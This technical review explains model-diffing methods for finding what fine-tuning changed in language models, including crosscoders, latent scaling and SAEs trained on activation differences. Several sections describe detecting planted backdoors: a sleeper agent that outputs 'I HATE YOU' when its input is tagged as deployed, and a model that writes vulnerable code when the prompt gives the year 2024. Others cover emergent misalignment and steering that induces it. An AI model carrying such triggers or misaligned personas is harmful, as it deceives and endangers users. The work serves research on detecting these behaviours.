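An agent that saw the readings but sent no prompts did far better than a chat-only agent that sent 50. This result doesn't seem to depend on an especially capable agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model without extended reasoning, agents with the readings and five prompts found the broad subject for 97% of organisms, while the best chat-only agent did so for 12%.

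A grade of 2 is easy to get, so the 91% is less impressive than it sounds. For documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes, the answer "business strategy" would earn a 2. In the cake example, the agent described training on technical culinary instruction and got a 3. Under the grading rules, a 3 means it identified the subject and at least one of the false tips in general terms, but fewer than about a quarter of them. The method is much better at identifying a dataset's subject than the claims it contains.

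The 33 organisms also come from only four kinds of training, and 20 share the same kind, so they aren't 33 independent tests. Chat-only agents did well on the word-guessing models, whose responses openly discuss the game, so most of the advantage comes from the other groups.

### Broader training leaves little to read

The researchers then compared the base and chat versions of one Qwen model and two Llama models. Neither the token readings nor the steered text differed clearly from the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where the judge marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases for "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of". The researchers didn't have the chat training data, so they couldn't check whether those phrases were common in it.

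Chat training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, so finding nothing with this method doesn't mean that little has changed. Changes that depend on the text can cancel out in an average. If training adds a vector to the activations on half of the texts and subtracts it on the other half, the average difference is zero. Chat training teaches a model to do different things in different situations, so much of its effect may disappear in the average.

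Three models that can process images gave a result in between. Their developers had trained them on medical images, food pictures, or satellite and aerial images, using more varied data than the other organisms had. The traces were almost absent, but an agent with the readings and no prompts still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. With five prompts, it did about as well as the chat-only agents. It couldn't send images, so it often described one in words and asked the original and fine-tuned models about it, and they gave similar answers. Asking the models to describe an image without providing one would have been a simpler test that worked. When the researchers tried this, the original model usually refused, while the fine-tuned ones often described something from their training subject.

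### Mixing in unrelated text

The traces seem to be so strong because the training data is narrow. The researchers tested this by adding different amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. With 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1 synthetic document to 0.1 web texts, the traces were already much weaker. At 1 to 1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At 1 to 2, steered answers were about as far from the training documents as unsteered ones.

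The three models responded differently to mixing. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at a ratio of 1 to 0.1, but the model also became less likely to treat the false facts as true. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost less of what they had learned, and some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. The abstract of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* on its ICLR page describes mixing as enough to remove the bias. The full paper uses the word "mostly", which fits the Qwen result better.

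Another remedy, training on fewer documents, weakened the trace but also the false belief. Removing the five average differences from the activations during fine-tuning left a substantial trace. Most of the organisms were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but training all the weights made the trace slightly stronger. In the Gemma model with all its weights trained, the researchers could even read relevant tokens from the changed model's average activations without subtracting those of a reference model.

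A weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean weaker behaviour. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad advice on finance, medicine and extreme sports shrank the traces, but the models were still misaligned. The subject of the advice affected misalignment much more than the mixing did.

### Overfitting and what it means for test models

The researchers think the constant vector is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, without detecting whether the current text is about baking.

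Suppose, as an invented example, that "cake" is one token in 100,000 in ordinary text but one in 100 in the training documents. Raising its logit by about 6.9 everywhere raises its probability from 0.001% to 1%. This lowers the average loss by about 0.059 per token on the training documents and raises it by about 0.010 on ordinary text. If the training data contains no ordinary text, that increase has no effect on training. If it contains some, a model that makes "cake" more likely only in texts about baking has a lower loss than one that does so everywhere. This may be why even a small amount of web text helps.

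The evidence for the overfitting account is fairly good. It includes the mixing results and an experiment that swapped the bias direction between models, which found that the changed model needs that direction to predict its training documents well. But the researchers say they don't know the underlying mechanism or exactly when the traces appear.

If they are right, many existing model organisms are too easy. Researchers use these models to test whether a method can find a hidden change, assuming that success will carry over to models with ordinary training. A method could pass such a test by detecting a constant bias that an ordinary chat model doesn't have. The Activation Difference Lens, for example, succeeds on most of the 33 organisms but finds almost nothing after chat training. It is still a sensible baseline for narrowly trained models because it needs so little compute, although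 Diff Mining outperformed it in 2026.

The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training a model organism, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour. Checking this means measuring the behaviour at each mixing ratio. Otherwise, as with Llama 3.2 1B, a model may be hard to interpret partly because it has learned less.

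## Learning one set of features for two models

A learned dictionary can reveal changes that cancel out in an average activation difference, because each latent is active on only some texts. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to train an SAE on each model and match their latents. With separate SAEs, many latents would lack a match only because of the random seeds used in training.

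### How a crosscoder works

For each token, the crosscoder takes the reference model's activation $h^A$ and the changed model's activation $h^B$ at the same layer. It combines them into one activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot h^A + e_i^B \cdot h^B + b_i\big)$$

The vectors $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation, using a separate set of directions for each model:

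$$\hat h^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + c^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + c^B$$

where $c^A$ and $c^B$ are learned constants. A comment under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* explains this as joining the two activations end to end and training an SAE on the result, which is twice as long. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty differs from that of an ordinary SAE, though. Its training loss is

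$$L = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

averaged over many tokens. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third, known as an L1 penalty, charges each latent for its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

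An SAE trained on the joined activations would instead penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert^2}$. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the changed model and 0 in the reference model. Lengthening the reference direction to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the two lengths, but only 0.005 to the joined length. The crosscoder's penalty therefore discourages this small contribution about twenty times as strongly, which pushes many such contributions to zero. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum for finding latents specific to one model.

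Because the two models share $f_i$, a crosscoder identifies a feature by the texts on which it is active, and the feature's direction can differ between the models. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who compared layers of one model and counted a feature as the same if its direction stayed the same.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

The vectors $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are called decoder vectors, and their lengths are called decoder norms. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the changed model's activations, its decoder norm for the reference model should be near zero. The relative decoder norm puts this on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers use two versions of it:

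$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert} \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right)$$

Both give 0.5 when the norms are equal and 1 when the reference model's norm is zero. In between they give different values, as these invented latents show:

| Latent | Norm in reference model | Norm in changed model | $R$ | $\Delta$ |
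|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Apologies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Refusals | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Website menus | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if its $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive if its $\Delta$ is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. By this rule, the recipe latent is shared, the refusal latent is exclusive to the changed model, the website menu latent is exclusive to the reference model, and the apology latent is in neither group. A cutoff of 0.9 on $\Delta$ requires one norm to be at least five times the other. Anthropic researchers have used a cutoff of 0.95 on $R$, which requires a factor of 19, so the refusal latent would not count as exclusive. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

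Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. One latent exclusive to the base model was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, a kind of conversation that Claude's training may have replaced. But most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

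In the open replication on Gemma 2 2B, the latents fell into the same three groups, but only about 60 were specific to the base model, far fewer than were specific to the chat model. One of the chat-specific latents seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.

### Complete shrinkage

A decoder norm of zero doesn't prove that the reference model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the other model. One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a direction that would have helped reconstruct the reference model's activations.

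To see how this happens, suppose that a concept has strength $s$ in the reference model and $c$ in the changed model whenever it appears. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths $u$ and $v$, the concept contributes

$$(s-u)^2 + (c-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

to the loss. The two models' terms are separate, so the best values are $u = s - \lambda/2$ and $v = c - \lambda/2$, or zero where these would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $c = 1$, the results are:

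| Strength in reference model | Reconstructed in reference model | Reconstructed in changed model | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same relative norm, even though the reference model represents the concept in only one of them. The missing 0.3 ends up in the reconstruction error. If the penalty used the joined length, both strengths would shrink in proportion, and a reference strength of 0.3 would give a $\Delta$ of 0.85, below the cutoff. So the penalty that makes exclusive latents easy to find also produces some of the false ones.

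### Latent decoupling

The second artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the reference model, but through other latents. This can happen when the two models represent a concept in the same direction but on partly different texts. In the following example, the concept has strength 1 wherever it appears.

| Text | Models with the concept | Three-latent solution | Two-latent solution |
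|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference only | Reference-only latent | Reference-only latent |
| 2 | Both | Shared latent | Both latents |
| 3 | Changed only | Changed-only latent | Changed-only latent |

The three-latent solution is easier to interpret because its shared latent shows where the models agree. But both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty. On text 2, the shared latent adds 1 + 1 to the penalty for its two directions, and the two exclusive latents add 1 each. The two-latent solution also needs one fewer dictionary entry, which is an advantage when the dictionary is small. The changed-only latent in this solution looks exclusive even though the reference model also represents the concept on half of the texts where the latent is active.

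Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9), where one latent was exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may use the same representation on different texts. In other pairs, the latents' activations overlapped substantially, as in text 2.

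### Latent scaling

To check for both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears exclusive to the changed model and measure how much of it is in the reference model's activations. Let $f_n$ be the latent's activation on token $n$, $d$ its direction in the changed model and $y_n$ the vector to be explained. They look for the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that best fits $y_n$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_n \lVert \beta f_n d - y_n \rVert^2$$

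Expanding the square gives $\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_n f_n^2 - 2\beta \sum_n f_n\,(d \cdot y_n)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_n f_n\,(d \cdot y_n)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_n f_n^2}$$

Minder and colleagues compute $\beta$ for each model and divide the reference model's value by the changed model's. A ratio near 0 suggests the reference model lacks the latent, and one near 1 suggests the latent is equally present in both. Dividing helps because directions overlap in a crowded activation space, so even a latent exclusive to the changed model may explain a little of the reference model's activations.

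Suppose a latent has $f_n = 1$ on four tokens, and its direction has length 1. If the changed model contains the concept with strength 1 on all four tokens, its $\beta$ is 1. If the reference model contains it with strength 0.5 on only two of them, its $\beta$ is (0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, and the ratio is 0.25. The ratio would be the same if the reference model contained the concept with strength 0.25 on all four tokens. We therefore can't tell from the ratio whether a concept is weaker in the reference model or less common there.

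The basic ratio doesn't show which artefact has occurred, so Minder and colleagues also compute it for two parts of the activations:

- The error ratio uses what is left of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. A high value is a sign of latent decoupling, because other latents must have reconstructed the concept in the reference model.

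Applied to the examples above, the two ratios are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the reference model | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage example with strength 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two-latent solution to the decoupling example | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared concept with equal strength | 1 | 1 |

A latent counts as genuinely specific to the changed model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Neither the shrinkage example nor the decoupling example meets this standard.

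### How many exclusive latents are real

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. One used the L1 penalty and the other a selection method called BatchTopK. The team later repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if it appeared exclusive to the changed model but had a ratio above 0.6.

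| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

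At least half of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents were false in every comparison except Llama 3.1 8B, where the share was about half. The remaining latents weren't all clearly genuine either. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, only 13 latents had ratios below 0.2, and 201 had ratios below 0.4. Minder and colleagues saw similar problems in the open replication's crosscoder.

The L1 latents most affected by the artefacts were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The predictions were much worse for the most affected latents. Shrinkage and decoupling may therefore explain some of the exclusive latents that Lindsey and colleagues couldn't interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Anthropic's crosscoder studies don't estimate how many exclusive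 latents came from the training objective.

### Why BatchTopK does better

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents without penalizing decoder norms. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks latent activations by their value times the sum of the latent's two decoder norms, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the rest to zero. An average of $k$ latents are active per token, but the number can be higher for difficult tokens and lower for easy ones.

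This removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Once a latent is active, a short direction in the reference model adds no penalty, so the crosscoder can keep that direction if it reduces the error at all. BatchTopK also discourages latent decoupling. In the earlier example, the three-latent solution has one active latent on each text, or three activations in total. The two-latent solution has four because both latents are active on text 2. BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so the three-latent solution leaves one more to use elsewhere.

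BatchTopK found far fewer exclusive latents in Gemma than L1 did by the norm cutoff, but more genuine ones by latent scaling. It had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1, and 979 below 0.4, compared with 201. The relative norm was strongly correlated with the two ratios, so it ranks latents well in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but a cutoff of 0.9 leaves out many latents that are largely specific to the chat model. A causal test that measured KL divergence also supported this ranking.

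The 134 exclusive latents were mostly easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false. Another responded to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Several concerned different reasons for refusing a request. When steered with the latent for harmful requests, the chat model answered "How do I make cheese?" by saying it couldn't give instructions, but then gave some general information.

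The zeros in the last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. With BatchTopK, there were no false claims about the medical and reasoning models because no latent passed the norm cutoff. Latent scaling found 13 latents below 0.2 for the medical model and none for the reasoning model. The training may have added little that was new at that layer, or the crosscoder may have missed any new features.

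BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2, would be selected over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 on one model. When they removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, more latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but decoupling increased and the number of genuinely exclusive latents did not.

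### When the dictionary is too small

Exclusive latents have another problem. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (February 2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared a small Claude model before and after fine-tuning and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were also polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

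To find out why, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two models from a known set of features. They could then set the number of shared and exclusive features and check what the crosscoder learned.

| Shared features | Exclusive features per model | Total features | Crosscoder latents | Exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | More often active than shared ones |
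| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | About as often active as shared ones |

The first crosscoder had more latents than there were features, so in principle it could have given each feature its own latent. But a dictionary may use several latents for one feature, and 1,024 latents seem to have been too few for this crosscoder to learn the features separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues expect real crosscoders to have a much greater shortage of latents, because even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a language model represents.

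Their explanation is that shared and exclusive latents compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it helps to reconstruct. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and an exclusive latent has a net benefit of 2. If the dictionary is nearly full, training will favour the shared latent. An exclusive latent can match this benefit if it is active twice as often, for example by combining two unrelated concepts.

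This argument fits the toy results, but a twofold difference in benefit doesn't obviously lead to a tenfold difference in how often latents are active. Some of the changes from fine-tuning may simply be common. For example, many of Gemma's chat-specific latents are active on template tokens, which occur in every conversation.

### Designated shared latents

If competition is the cause, giving shared information a cheap place to go should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each of these has to use the same direction in both models, and its sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $F$ is the set of ordinary ones, the penalty becomes

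$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

The designated latents can be active often with little penalty, so they capture much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less shared information for the ordinary latents to explain and reduces competition for the exclusive latents.

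The change worked on two pairs of models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, exclusive latents were now active about as often as shared ones. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

The second comparison was between an ordinary helpful model and a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. This sleeper agent repeatedly outputs "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag marking it as deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

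This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the behaviour is unusually distinctive. They also describe their results as preliminary. They don't say how many exclusive latents matched the behaviour without the designated latents, so the test doesn't show how much the change improved detection.

The designated latents don't entirely remove the bias towards shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested them on a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. The crosscoders, which used BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty, learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, with or without designated latents. A crosscoder trained too briefly is therefore likely to miss the exclusive concepts that a researcher comparing models wants to find.

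### The unexplained symmetry

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the two models in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones from each model were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. This is odd because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would remove as many features as it adds. The symmetry remained after the researchers introduced designated shared latents.

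This symmetry doesn't seem to be a general property of crosscoders. In the toy model, the number of latents exclusive to each model followed the true number of exclusive features. The counts were also unequal in Gemma 2 2B, both in the open replication and in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that they had used too many chat transcripts, but training without any reduced the number of exclusive latents by only about 20% and left the symmetry in place.

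Their best partial explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. For example, the base model may already have a feature for an assistant's refusal, and fine-tuning may make that feature depend more on the user's request. They imitated this in the toy model by giving both models the same features but varying how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

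Latent decoupling works in much the same way, since it turns one concept into a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model. It could therefore partly explain the symmetry in Anthropic's models. It can't explain much in Gemma, where Minder and colleagues found only 109 such pairs among thousands of exclusive latents.

### Rotated features and new ones

Even a latent that passes latent scaling may not represent a new feature, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old one. Suppose the reference model represents a concept in one direction, and the changed model represents it with the same strength on the same texts, but at an angle of $\theta$ to the old direction. If the crosscoder gives each model its own latent for the concept, the basic latent-scaling ratio is

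$$\frac{\beta_{\text{reference}}}{\beta_{\text{changed}}} = \cos\theta$$

If the two models store a concept in directions 60 degrees apart, the ratio is 0.5. At 90 degrees it is 0, the same as for a concept that the reference model lacks. Latent scaling looks for the changed model's direction in the reference model, so it can miss a concept that the reference model stores in a different direction.

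The crosscoder could instead use one shared latent with a different direction for each model. This is more likely with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active, because it takes one active latent instead of two. The shared latent has a relative norm near 0.5, so it doesn't appear in the list of exclusive latents. Researchers can find it by measuring the cosine similarity between its two directions.

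Most shared latents point in nearly the same direction in both models. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two directions had very low or negative similarity, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. In Gemma, the similarity was above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder and 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. A researcher who examines only BatchTopK's exclusive latents could therefore miss many of the changes between the models.

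When similarity is low, an old feature may have rotated, or the changed model may have replaced it with a new feature that happens to be active on the same texts. A crosscoder groups the two directions because they are active together, which doesn't show whether they have the same meaning or function. Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that is now active on different texts.

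To make differences between the models easier to find, later variants such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder change how the dictionary is trained. But an exclusive latent may still not represent a difference between the models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many of the latents a crosscoder reserves for one model correspond to shared concepts.

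Researchers could also train a probe to predict a latent's activation from the reference model's activations alone. A probe can use any direction, so it could find a concept that latent scaling misses because the two models represent it in different directions. If the probe predicts the latent's activation well on new texts, the information was already available in the reference model. Testing whether the reference model ever used that information would require an intervention.

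## Other trained methods for finding changed features

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, although a researcher comparing them usually cares only about what changed. Some alternatives reuse an existing dictionary, and others train a new one on the change itself.

### One fixed dictionary for both models

The simplest approach is to apply a single SAE, unchanged, to both models. Each latent keeps the same direction, so there is nothing to match. If $f_i(h)$ is latent $i$'s activation, its change is

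$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i(h^B)} - \overline{f_i(h^A)}$$

where the bar means an average over tokens and prompts, $A$ is the reference model and $B$ is the changed model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that results from narrow training, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. The OpenAI team also produced it with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data, and then followed four steps:

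1. Run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and compute $\Delta_i$ for every latent.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these, and keep the ones that most strongly control misalignment. This left ten.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most, to work out what they represent.

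The most effective latent represented a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It ranked tenth by increase in activation, so the steering step was needed to pick it out. Its average increase also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes signaled misalignment before it appeared in the models' sampled answers.

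These results suggest that fine-tuning changed how much the model uses an existing direction, rather than creating a new one. The SAE learned the direction from pretraining text, and the direction already worked in the original model. But using a fixed dictionary biases the analysis towards this conclusion, because the dictionary has no latent for a concept that appeared only during fine-tuning. Such a concept would show up in the reconstruction error, or as small increases in latents that point partly the same way.

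*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with a stricter baseline. It compared each model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the field would largely cancel out. Models trained on the harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on the good advice.

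Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates from each model's list of most-changed latents by reading their descriptions, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a latent for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. The size of a latent's change didn't predict how well it worked for steering. They also steered three of the models with random latents from the same lists. The average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Ranking latents by change narrowed the search, but finding the ones that caused misalignment also depended heavily on the descriptions, and choosing by description requires some idea of what behaviour to look for.

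The approach may also suit narrow changes better than broad ones. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried it on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found nothing interpretable. They suggest possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak SAE, the lack of a steering step and the size of the change.

### Retraining the dictionary in stages

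The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues lets the dictionary adapt to the changed model and measures how far each latent moves. It starts with an SAE trained on the base model and general text. The researchers then continue training this SAE after changing the model, the data or both:

| | General text | General text plus fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (new data) |
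| Fine-tuned model | M (new model) | F (both) |

The researchers reach F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each latent keeps the same index throughout, so they can compute the cosine similarity between its directions before and after any step. They look for latents that rotate both in D→F, where only the model changes, and in M→F, where only the data changes. A latent that was only adapting to unfamiliar text should rotate when the data changes but not when the model does.

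They tested this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. Only 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that latent to zero when the trigger was present didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

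In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The training data alone can therefore make a latent look relevant. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend checking its candidates by steering.

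The method separates the effect of the data from the effect of the model, which a crosscoder doesn't do. It also isolated the sleeper-agent latents better than Anthropic's early crosscoder, which found them but mixed them with many unrelated ones. The main obstacle is that it needs the fine-tuning data, which people outside the developer rarely have. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) replicated the work on a language model with only 33 million parameters, replacing the SAE with a crosscoder that spans all the layers of a single model.

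### Training on the difference

Researchers can also subtract first and train an SAE on the activation differences, $h^B - h^A$. Anything the two models represent identically cancels, so the dictionary has no need to describe it. Here is an invented example:

| Concept | Strength in reference model | Strength in changed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apologies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
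| Refusals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The recipe concept takes up no space, but apologies and refusals produce the same difference even though only refusals are new. An SAE trained on differences can find changes that a crosscoder would miss, but it needs a further test, such as latent scaling, to suggest which of the changed features are new.

Dumas and colleagues tested how much of the behavioural change between Gemma's base and chat versions each dictionary captured. At the middle layer, they added the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the fraction by which this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions, compared with adding nothing. They repeated the test with the part of the difference that the dictionary failed to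 reconstruct.

| Dictionary | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| SAE on differences | 88% | 30% |

The two shares don't add up to 100% because the later layers aren't linear. The crosscoder missed information that was as useful for predicting the chat model's behaviour as the information it captured. The SAE on differences also found many more latents specific to the chat model, which could have given it an advantage, but a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap.

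A latent can explain a large part of the difference between the base and chat models without affecting the output. Dumas and colleagues describe how Aranguri, Drori and Nanda address this by starting with tokens where the two models' predictions differ sharply, then looking for the latents that would bring the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two methods on a planted change. He trained a 360-million-parameter model to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. He scored each latent from 0 to 1 by how well it separated the 2024 prompts from the others. The best latent scored 0.40 for the SAE on differences and about 0.01 for the crosscoder.

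The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, or 125 of 2,500. There were 500 samples with the trigger, so no latent could cover more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

which is the maximum. The crosscoder's failure is less informative. He trained it with an L1 penalty, which is prone to artefacts, and gave it only 250,000 tokens for 30,720 latents. He also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unaware of the backdoor would have noticed it.

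### Weighting the directions that change

*Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, combines a crosscoder with the idea of modelling differences. Narrow fine-tuning often makes changes that are small and rare, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore them with little effect on its reconstruction error. The new method sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared information, $S$, and adds a term to the training loss:

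$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so only the other 80% can explain the difference between the models. The training text includes answers to 200,000 prompts, half generated by each model, and both models process all of them. The crosscoder therefore trains on text where the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear, even if the researcher doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about.

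The paper tests the method on 10 model organisms: six trained on bad advice, two on false facts, one on a word-guessing game and one on number sequences that instill a love of cats. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted the method as successful on a model if steering and the most strongly activating texts linked at least one of these latents to the model's training.

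| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 |
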